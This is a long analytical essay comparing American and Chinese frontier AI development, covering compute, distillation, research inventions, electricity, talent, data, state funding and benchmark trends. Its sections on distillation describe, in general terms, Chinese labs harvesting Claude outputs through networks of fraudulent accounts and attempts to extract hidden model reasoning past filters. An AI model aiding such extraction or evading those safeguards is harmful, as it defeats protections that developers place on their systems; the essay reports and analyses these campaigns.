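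*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists how much computing power was used to develop individual advances. Developing the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 running at full speed could do in about 11 hours. Developing FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up models, would take about a week on one H100. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 5,000 times as many operations as developing FlashAttention. Any serious Chinese lab has enough chips to make discoveries on this scale.

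A new method only narrows the gap if it helps Chinese labs more than American ones. If it makes everyone three times as efficient, both sides have three times as much effective compute, and R, the ratio of American to Chinese compute, is still 16. To cancel the American advantage, Chinese labs would need to stay 16 times as efficient as American labs. But they publish many of their best methods, and American companies can copy them within months and also have enough chips to use them.

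ChinaTalk also cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find improvements faster. A lab with more chips can test more ideas, and can test them on large models, where ideas that worked on small ones sometimes fail. ChinaTalk adds that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. A shortage of chips may change which problems Chinese researchers work on, and it has probably made them better at cutting costs, but it doesn't make them better at research overall.

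China's strongest models aren't especially small or cheap to run. Kimi K3 is enormous, and its successor costs more per task than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores higher.

At IFP's implied growth rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to an American compute advantage of about 4.5 times. Chinese labs therefore perform as though they had 3.6 times as much compute as they do. Allowing two extra months for unreleased American models lowers that factor to about 2.3. Some of this extra performance may come from Chinese labs using their chips more carefully, or devoting a larger share of them to their best model. IFP attributes most of it to distillation, which American labs can't use to the same extent because they have no stronger rival to copy.

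## How much of China's progress depends on following American models?

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published several sets of figures on how often Chinese labs query its models for training data. It is much harder to establish how much this improves the labs' own models.

### Why copying an ability costs less than discovering it

A model that learns by reinforcement learning has to find good solutions itself. If it solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, it writes 2 million tokens for every success. A stronger model that solves such problems reliably can supply a worked solution in 10,000 tokens. The developer of the weaker model, the "student", also avoids many of the failed experiments that the stronger model's developer ran.

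DeepSeek measured the effect in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, made by Alibaba, on solutions that R1 had written. Epoch AI lists the results on AIME (a mathematics contest), MATH (a broader set of contest problems) and the science test GPQA:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
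| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored 3 points below R1 on MATH with less than a twentieth of R1's total parameters. The smallest achieved most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than random guessing among four options. Training on worked solutions seems to transfer a way of solving problems more easily than knowledge.

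Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. The reduction is probably smaller for general ability. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat similar open models with a sixth of the training text, and Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on the efficiency gain in that project. Overall, it guesses that distillation reduces the compute a lab needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

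The text needed for distillation is cheap to buy, but using it well is harder. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that many would cost $80,000 at the $20 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5's output. Wildeford and Bearman warn in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training and don't always improve the result. A lab also still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning for its model to reason well across many kinds of task.

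### Permitted and forbidden distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI and Google Cloud offer customers tools for distillation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which made smaller open-weight versions of its best image generator. DeepSeek's experiment was also permitted, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and Alibaba had published the weights of the student models.

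A lab breaks the rules if it trains a competing model on a service's outputs when the service's terms forbid it. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean covert, industrial-scale campaigns, which it says usually rely on networks of accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment details. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a lab there would break its rules by using Claude, even without training on the answers.

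Breaking a company's terms of service isn't necessarily theft under the law. Wildeford and Bearman want Washington to sanction the labs, but they concede that treating a collection of answers as a stolen trade secret would be a novel reading of the statute. Whether a developer had permission also doesn't affect the capability gap, because a model learns as much from an answer bought openly as from one obtained by fraud.

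### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven labs and gave much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
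|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | 13 million | |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | 3.4 million | |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | 150,000 | |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

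The other two labs were MiniMax again and SenseTime, which allegedly bought recorded conversations with Claude. Anthropic had told two senators in June that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

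The Chinese labs did not train on every exchange with Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed customers its answers, though they also saved at least some of those answers for training. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help build its training environments and research model designs, which is more like engineering work than copying a model.

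Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. These claims are specific, but outsiders can't check them without Anthropic's account records. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses, and has asked Congress to penalise them and tighten chip controls.

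Others have made similar accusations. On 12 February OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, TechInformed reports. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not claim that it had directed them. They presumably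 relied in part on the American companies' own records, so the advisory is only partly independent confirmation.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, and The Next Web reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment. In AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry defends them, calling the claims groundless, saying that companies everywhere distil models, and accusing Washington of double standards. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who thinks Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder".

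The complaint about double standards is partly justified, since music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. But that is an argument about fairness, and the ministry didn't address the accounts, dates and volumes that Anthropic described. Chinese labs have very likely trained on American models' outputs on a large scale, even if some of the figures are wrong.

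### Did the copying make the models better?

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how good a lab's models became. In the February disclosure, MiniMax had 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but in April McGuire judged DeepSeek's V4 to be China's best model. DeepSeek may have used other American models or accounts that nobody detected. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, accepts that data from such exchanges can help a lab catch up much faster, but finds the impact of the February campaigns "very mixed".

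The timing also doesn't fully fit Anthropic's claim that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Qwen3.7-Max came out on 19 May, before Alibaba could have collected most of the 151 million exchanges. Those exchanges could have helped Qwen4 Max, which came out in November, but it is still well behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Arena's agent tasks.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs have copied most in agentic coding, where a model carries out a programming project in many steps, and that they are also closest to the frontier there. This pattern fits distillation, but it would also fit labs improving mostly on their own, because code can be checked automatically and so suits reinforcement learning. Chinese models were still far behind on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, so their gains may be narrower than their public scores suggest.

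### From 13 months to seven

Based on compute, IFP predicts a 13-month American lead. It estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with the Qwen students. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the measured lag.

At the growth rate IFP's figures imply, gaining 6.5 months is equivalent to having four times the compute. This is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves a lab several times its compute, but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates rely on the same experiments with R1.

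Those experiments are a weak basis for estimating the gain at the frontier. The student models were smaller than their teacher, could learn from all of its reasoning, and were tested on tasks the teacher was especially good at. Chinese labs want very large models with broad abilities, and American companies reveal only part of their models' reasoning. The measured saving also ranged from several-fold to more than a hundredfold depending on the test, so choosing a fourfold gain requires a good deal of judgement.

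The match with the measured lag is also weak support. The lag would be the same if distillation recovered three months and careful engineering recovered the rest. If American companies hold back their best models for longer, making the true American lead nine months, all these explanations together have only four months to account for.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk widened the estimate to cover every benefit of coming second, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind the leader to escape the wind. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and automatically scored practice tasks. Sellers often offer the same material more widely some months later, so a lab that waits can get it for perhaps a tenth of the price. Followers also pick up ideas from blog posts, gossip and researchers who change jobs, and spies may steal unpublished ideas.

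Just knowing that something is possible helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small team of academics nearly reproduced within seven months of its release despite limited public information.

ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast following, which is roughly the measured lag of seven months plus the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to following. But the same essay adds two months to the American lead for unreleased models, and including those months here would give 15 to 16. Chinese labs would then be doing worse than expected for their compute. That could be true, but a simpler explanation is that following saves them less than 6.5 months.

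Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in chip controls. The lower end of that range is close to IFP's figure, while the upper end would also require a much larger hardware gap.

All these estimates also assume that Chinese labs would carry on as before without American models to learn from. In practice they would spend more on their own data and experiments, and could learn from each other's open models. Following American models probably puts China three to seven months ahead of where it would otherwise be today, and losing the ability to follow them could set it back by less than that in the long term.

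### What Chinese labs invented

Two of DeepSeek's inventions show how a lab with few chips can make real advances. The first, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a language model uses while it writes. The model keeps a record of every earlier token, and in long texts this record can limit how fast it works. MLA compresses each token's record into a much smaller set of numbers.

The second, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. A common older method trains a second large model to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

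advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers like the two correct ones more likely and answers like the six wrong ones less likely.

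DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1. It also reports that R1-Zero learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning without first studying worked examples. This is good evidence that a Chinese lab could develop this ability largely by itself, once OpenAI had shown with o1 that it was possible. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The US agencies object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Both sides may be partly right, since a lab can invent a better training method and still apply it to a model that learned from another lab's model.

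American developers can use these inventions because DeepSeek published them. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, trained Olmo 3's reasoning models with a modified version of GRPO. The largest American companies don't reveal enough about their training to show how much they have borrowed.

Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can offset a tenfold compute gap, partly because American labs borrow ideas too. It also notes that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what works. This spending is evidence that Chinese labs do more than imitate and that imitation alone isn't enough.

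### Hiding the reasoning

A model's written reasoning is especially useful to a lab that wants to copy the model, because it includes the steps as well as the answer. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were hiding their models' full reasoning and using automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. Claude gives users a summary instead. Anthropic added further protection with Fable 5.1 in September and can require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

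According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these steps have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Both figures are self-reported, and they measure different things.

Even a 99 percent cut in exchanges might leave a useful amount of data. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens in its 13 million exchanges. At that length, 1.5 million exchanges would contain nearly 12 billion tokens, about three times the amount needed to distil R1. The exchanges would be less valuable without the full reasoning, but attackers could still collect the answers and code, which paying customers have to see. Anthropic expects attackers to adapt.

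Protecting a model from copying also depends on what other companies do. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking ability after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to other American models. Withholding a model is more reliable. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use.

If IFP is right and the new measures work completely, China's lag should rise from about seven months towards 13 months. A lag can't grow by more than a month each month, so it couldn't reach 13 months before about March 2027. Chinese models released in October and November 2026 are a poor test of this, because their developers had probably collected much of the data earlier. If the lag is still seven months in late 2027, either the measures have failed or China depended on American models less than IFP thought.

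### Can a follower overtake?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Copying does help a lab less as it gets closer to the labs it copies, and stops helping once it has caught up with all of them, but Chinese labs also do their own research.

In an example on the invented scale from the first section, American models gain 10 points a year. Each year, Chinese models gain some points from their own labs' research, plus half a point for every point by which they trail, because a larger gap leaves more to copy.

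| Chinese gain from own research | Gap settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 8 points | 9.6 months |
| 8 points a year | 4 points | 4.8 months |
| 10 points a year | 0 points | None |

In the first row, China would fall 4 points further behind every year without copying. Copying holds the gap at 8 points but can't close it. China gets ahead only if its own research produces more than 10 points a year, so following American models can help it take the lead only by making Chinese labs better at research.

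Following American models could help Chinese labs develop their own in two ways. A cheap model close to the frontier earns money, and engineers who rebuild an American method learn how to run large experiments. A lab keeps the money and the skill even when there is nothing left to copy. Wildeford and Bearman add that a lab with a good coding model can use it to write training software and generate data for the next one. The money probably helps less than it would elsewhere, because export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy with it. Skill is harder to restrict, and it can matter, as DeepSeek showed when it built R1 while following OpenAI and other labs then spent some months catching up.

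A distilled model can also beat a model it learned from at particular tasks, because its developer can train it on the outputs of several American models with different strengths, then continue with reinforcement learning. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes a White House memo's claim that such models never match the original's full performance, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. Moonshot's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may be another. But GLM 5.1's successor was still months behind the frontier in AISI's hacking tests.

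There is little sign so far that following American models has made Chinese labs better at research than American ones. Their lag on Epoch AI's index has gone up and down, when it should have shrunk steadily if experience were giving them an edge. Chinese researchers may still have improved a great deal without closing the gap, since American labs were improving too and had far more chips for experiments.

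## Could electricity, talent, data or state support put China ahead?

China can't take the lead by copying American models, so it would need advantages of its own. People who expect it to lead usually point to its power stations, engineers, data and government. Their best argument is about the next decade more than the next year. China already has the electricity for enormous data centres and trains about half of the world's leading AI researchers. If its companies learn to make enough good chips and the government fully backs one or two developers, the United States could run short of electricity and talent at about the time China has enough chips.

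### Outbuilding the United States

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the electricity argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought China could compete if it managed to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". His case for the first half has three steps:

- The largest training clusters will eventually cost a trillion dollars and need about 100 gigawatts (GW) of power. Power and construction will then limit them more than chips do.
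- China's chips are good enough. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B offered only two to three times less performance for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip.
- China builds faster. In ten years it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American projects can spend a decade on permits and environmental reviews.

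The figures on generation support him. Energy Institute data reproduced by AIgazine show that China generated over 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, up 74 percent in ten years, and the United States about 4,600, up 6 percent. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, which is 19 percent of American output and less than 9 percent of Chinese output. Over the decade, China added enough generation in an average year to supply another 49 GW around the clock, while the United States added enough for about 3 GW. At those rates, China would need two years to add enough electricity for such a cluster, and the United States would need more than thirty.

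Construction has since sped up. According to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026), China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025 and will add more than 3,400 GW over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States. Most of the new capacity is solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum much of the time, so these figures overstate the extra electricity. China didn't build this capacity for AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025) traces the expansion to Beijing's wish to import less fuel, cut pollution and become a manufacturing superpower.

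Qian objects that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China has less electricity per person than the United States. Neither point matters much to a developer, who needs spare power in one place. David Fishman, a specialist in Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that the availability of power isn't even in question in China.

Her other objection, that electricity is useless for AI without chips and memory, is much stronger. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. If they were all H100s, they would draw about 3.6 GW, and China's generation grows by that much every four weeks on average. Even if Chinese chips needed three times as much power for the same work, the whole stock would use less than three months' growth in generation. China already has far more electricity than its AI chips can use, so building more power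 stations won't change how many models it can train.

Cheap power makes weak chips more useful. Chan describes Huawei systems, such as the CloudMatrix 384, that make up for weak chips by linking many of them together, which uses more electricity than comparable American systems do. But this approach also takes more chips and more memory, and China is short of both.

### When would power limit the United States more?

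*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that power is already the main constraint on AI progress. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and the wait for an electrical transformer has grown from about two years to four or five. Morgan Stanley has forecast a shortfall of 44 GW within three years, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China vs U.S.*. Elon Musk, quoted in *Power Divide*, predicted in early 2026 that companies would soon be making more chips than they could switch on, except in China.

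CSIS may be right about the United States, but that doesn't mean China benefits. If half of the 12 GW were never built, the remaining 6 GW would still exceed the 3.6 GW that all of China's AI chips might draw. Not all of that capacity is for AI, but it represents only one year of construction.

The balance could change as clusters grow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site would grow from about 1 GW in autumn 2026 to 10 GW in mid-2029 and 100 GW in early 2032. A 10 GW cluster would use about 2 percent of the electricity the United States generates now. Local grids might struggle to supply it, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a training run of that size over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.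 A 100 GW cluster would strain the national supply. On these figures, total electricity supply probably won't become the tightest limit on American training before about 2030, although late transformer deliveries and slow permits will keep delaying individual sites.

Even then, American computing power would keep growing. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so companies could do 40 percent more computing each year with the same electricity by replacing old chips. If American computing power grew only that fast while China's grew 2.8-fold a year, the sixteenfold gap between the top labs would halve each year and close in four years. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore works best if transformative AI is still some way off in the 2030s and China has solved its chip problem by then.

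### Where the researchers go

Several of China's best-known AI leaders trained or worked in the United States, which has raised fears of a brain drain to China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) started with 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Of these, 100 had done their first degree in China and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries.

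The share of people in the study who stayed in the United States is close to the usual rate. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese students who earn doctorates there have stayed long term. Very few people in the study went to China, despite six years of visa trouble, a pandemic and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

Even a small outflow can matter, though, if a single returnee's company can build China's best model. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Another also founded a start-up, two took leading roles at technology giants, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

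The study also covers only people who had reached the United States by 2019. It can't show how many younger researchers never leave China, and the authors of later NeurIPS papers suggest that the number is rising:

| Share of NeurIPS researchers sampled | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Working at an American institution | 59% | 42% |

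Almost everyone at a Chinese institution presumably did a first degree in China, so dividing the second row by the first gives a rough share of Chinese-trained researchers who work at Chinese institutions. The estimate for 2019 is 38 percent, close to the 37 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang report. For 2022, where they have no figure, it is about 57 percent. 80,000 Hours also says that more and more of China's best researchers are staying.

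Conference papers probably make China look stronger than it is at the frontier. Recorded Future ranks Tsinghua and Peking universities first and second by papers accepted at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish much of their most valuable work. Qian says Chinese labs have trouble attracting people from the United States because they pay about an eighth as much and have too few chips for researchers to try out their ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

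Talent is still China's most promising long-term advantage. American AI depends heavily on Chinese researchers, who make up 35.7 percent of the top researchers in the United States by Qian's figures. If they stop coming, the United States will lose talent and China will gain it. The effect would be slow, because a student who chooses Beijing over Stanford this year won't lead a major project for several years, and will still need chips then.

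### What China's data are good for

Most of the data China can draw from its extensive surveillance and its population of over a billion are the wrong kind for training language models, though its government calls data a strategic national asset. Video of a street crossing can help train a system that recognises faces, but it doesn't teach a language model to prove a theorem or repair a program.

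China has less accessible text for training models than one might expect from its population. Qian estimates that about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese. Much of the best Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Rednote, which block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. Tencent may benefit from the text on WeChat, which it owns, but DeepSeek and Moonshot don't. Chinese and American labs therefore pre-train mostly on the same largely Western internet.

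Post-training needs material that ordinary web use doesn't produce, such as hard problems with checkable answers, simulated offices for AI agents to work in, and experts' corrections. As post-training takes up more of the frontier labs' computing power, this material becomes more important relative to raw text. Qian says that the Chinese industry supplying it is at a very early stage compared with the American one. Chinese labs can buy some of it later and more cheaply, but that only helps them follow American labs.

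Users' requests are another source of data, because they show developers where a model fails. The United States is ahead here too. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours.

Robotics may be the exception. Chan reports that Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to record their movements. Such recordings aren't available online in the quantities that text is, so a government willing to pay for them could give its companies a real lead in robotics.

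### Plans and money

China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It called for more basic research, better training and recruitment, new laws, and the use of AI across industry. The more recent AI Plus initiative aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services. Companies and local officials can learn from these documents what Beijing wants, but the documents aren't budgets. Qian complains that foreigners often mistake the stated ambitions for achievements.

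Actual spending is hard to trace. In May 2025 Recorded Future estimated, with low confidence, that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. Provinces and cities do more through guidance funds, which combine public and private money. Large companies spend far more than either government:

| Source of money | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National government, civilian AI research | $2.8 billion budgeted for 2025 | Several billion dollars a year |
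| Guidance funds, AI broadly defined | | About $16 billion a year |
| Large companies | $650 billion planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Over $53 billion planned over three years by Alibaba |

The company figures are from Chan's testimony in April 2026, and the American companies have since raised their plans. Alibaba's figure works out to about $18 billion a year, a ninth of the average for the four American companies. Even if China's new national guidance fund raised its full $138 billion and spent it within a year, that would equal only about a fifth of what the four companies planned.

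The labs themselves are further apart financially. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot had raised more than a billion dollars by late 2025, about the price of one frontier training run. American labs have found money easier to get. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first constraint on growth in frontier computing.

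Beijing could make up for some of this. It has spent heavily on chip factories for years and could also fund three or four AI labs. The labs could then hire more people and pay for better data, but money would help less with chips, which they can't simply buy.

### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

People who study Chinese policy disagree about whether China's government is racing to build AGI. CSET says it is, but Chan disagrees. Recorded Future is closer to CSET, judging that the Chinese and American governments almost certainly both see leadership in the race to AGI as critical to national security.

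Beijing's actions fit Chan's view better. The government turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to protect the domestic chip industry. If it had expected AGI within two or three years and wanted to be first, it would probably have bought every chip it could get. The decision is also consistent with wanting AGI later, on Chinese hardware. Chan compares the national effort on semiconductors to the Manhattan Project and notes that the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the export controls. China has therefore mobilised to develop chips, which every route to AGI would need, but has not made a similar effort for AGI itself.

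Aschenbrenner expected the government to change its mind once AI began automating programmers' work and earning huge revenues. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious rival a year and a half later. Google already had its own AI chips, vast data centres and many of the field's best researchers, which weakens the comparison. His forecast also depends on a political decision, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his essay, found his predictions about politics less convincing than those about computing and energy.

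His warning still matters, because Beijing could change course quickly and might not announce it. A national AGI project that pooled the country's chips would improve China's chances more than an additional power station or plan would.

### What censorship and licensing cost

Many companies have obtained the approval they need to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by January 2025, according to Recorded Future. The process takes staff time and delays releases, which in turn delays revenue and user feedback. But a lab can keep training its next model while it waits.

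Censorship could also make the models worse. Filtering the training text removes knowledge, and training a model to avoid some subjects might make it evasive about others. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's V4 Pro suggest that the effect on the skills benchmarks measure is small. The model's weak spots included hacking and abstract puzzles, which have little to do with politics, whereas a large effect on general ability would probably make Chinese models do badly across the board. The findings are weak evidence about work on history, law or government, where a censored model might be much less useful.

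Better evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one with the political limits and one without, and giving both the same tests. Chinese developers have no obvious reason to publish such a comparison. For now, censorship seems to hold them back only modestly, and much less than the shortage of chips does. It could hold them back more if the Communist Party came to see capable AI as a threat to its control and imposed much stricter rules. Aschenbrenner considered that possibility and advised Americans not to count on it.

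### Adoption and robots

China's best claim to be ahead today is in putting AI to use. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and developers have built more new versions of them. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are testing humanoids on their assembly lines.

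Downloads are weak evidence about who will build the most capable model next. Many developers choose Qwen because it is free and good enough. When they run it on their own computers, Alibaba gets neither a fee nor a record of where the model failed, while OpenAI gets both when someone pays to use ChatGPT. China also has excellent suppliers of the motors, batteries and sensors that robots need, but being good at making robots doesn't produce a better language model. Chan himself ranks American companies first in self-driving technology and in the AI models that control robots.

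Others think adoption matters most. Recorded Future expects the spread of AI to decide which country gains most from it, although it couldn't tell which was ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says China is most likely to dominate in applications, because it already builds things like solar farms and high-speed railways better than the United States and its government can override worries about lost jobs. Both could be right even if an American company builds transformative AI first.

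Robotics bears more directly on who reaches transformative AI first. One of Karnofsky's routes to it is a system that can do most jobs for about what people cost, and many of those jobs are physical. If language models in both countries could plan such work and only cheap, reliable robots were missing, a Chinese company six months behind in language models could be the first to build a complete system. China's lead in making robots would have to outweigh America's lead in the software that runs them. It would also have to be true that nobody had already reached transformative AI by automating scientific research, which can begin on computers.

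## Would today's American lead last until transformative AI?

If the trends of 2026 continue, Chinese models will draw level with American ones within months on some measures and never on others. In a July article, scaling01 fitted trend lines to each country's record-setting models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese line passes the American one in late 2027, or in early 2027 according to the article's afterword. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the lines never cross.

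### What the trends predict

The table adds three simple extrapolations to the two by scaling01.

| Data | When Chinese models draw level |
|---|---|
| ECI, scaling01's trend lines | Never |
| ECI, DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) to Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Never |
| ECI, 31 December 2025 to 1 September 2026 | About September 2027 |
| Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines | Late 2027 |
| LiveBench, May to September 2026 | About the end of 2026 |

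The two added ECI rows use the same Epoch AI data and differ only in where they start. A line through the record-setting Chinese models from R1 to Kimi K3 rises by about 10.7 points a year, slower than the American frontier's 14. But in the first eight months of 2026, the best Chinese score rose from 146.5 to 157.3 while the best American score rose from 155.1 to 162.5. That narrowed the gap from 8.6 points to 5.2, and at that pace it would close in another year.

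Measuring from R1 makes later Chinese progress look slow because R1 came unusually close to the frontier, while measuring from the end of 2025 makes it look fast because Chinese developers had just had a slow autumn. The data also stop just before OpenAI released GPT-6 and Anthropic released Fable 5.1, so the gap was probably near a low point at that time.

The LiveBench row extrapolates from Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, in which the gap fell from 9 percent to 3. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Bloomberg's analysts did not extrapolate the trend themselves. They warned that rankings can shift quickly and that a shrinking gap doesn't mean Chinese companies will pass American ones.

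### Why the forecasts disagree

The Artificial Analysis index gave more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese labs have improved fastest. The index also can't go above 100, so a leader's score tends to rise more slowly as it nears the top. To test whether that ceiling explained the result, scaling01 converted the scores to a scale without one. Moonshot and Z.ai still improved faster at their peak than the American labs did.

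The article offers several other explanations, including distillation and luck in a short period with few models. It also picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, whose risky bets may have happened to pay off. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year on the ECI, more than OpenAI's 14.3 but less than Anthropic's 18.1, even without Mythos Preview. To take the lead, a Chinese lab has to improve faster than the fastest American lab, which is harder than beating the American average.

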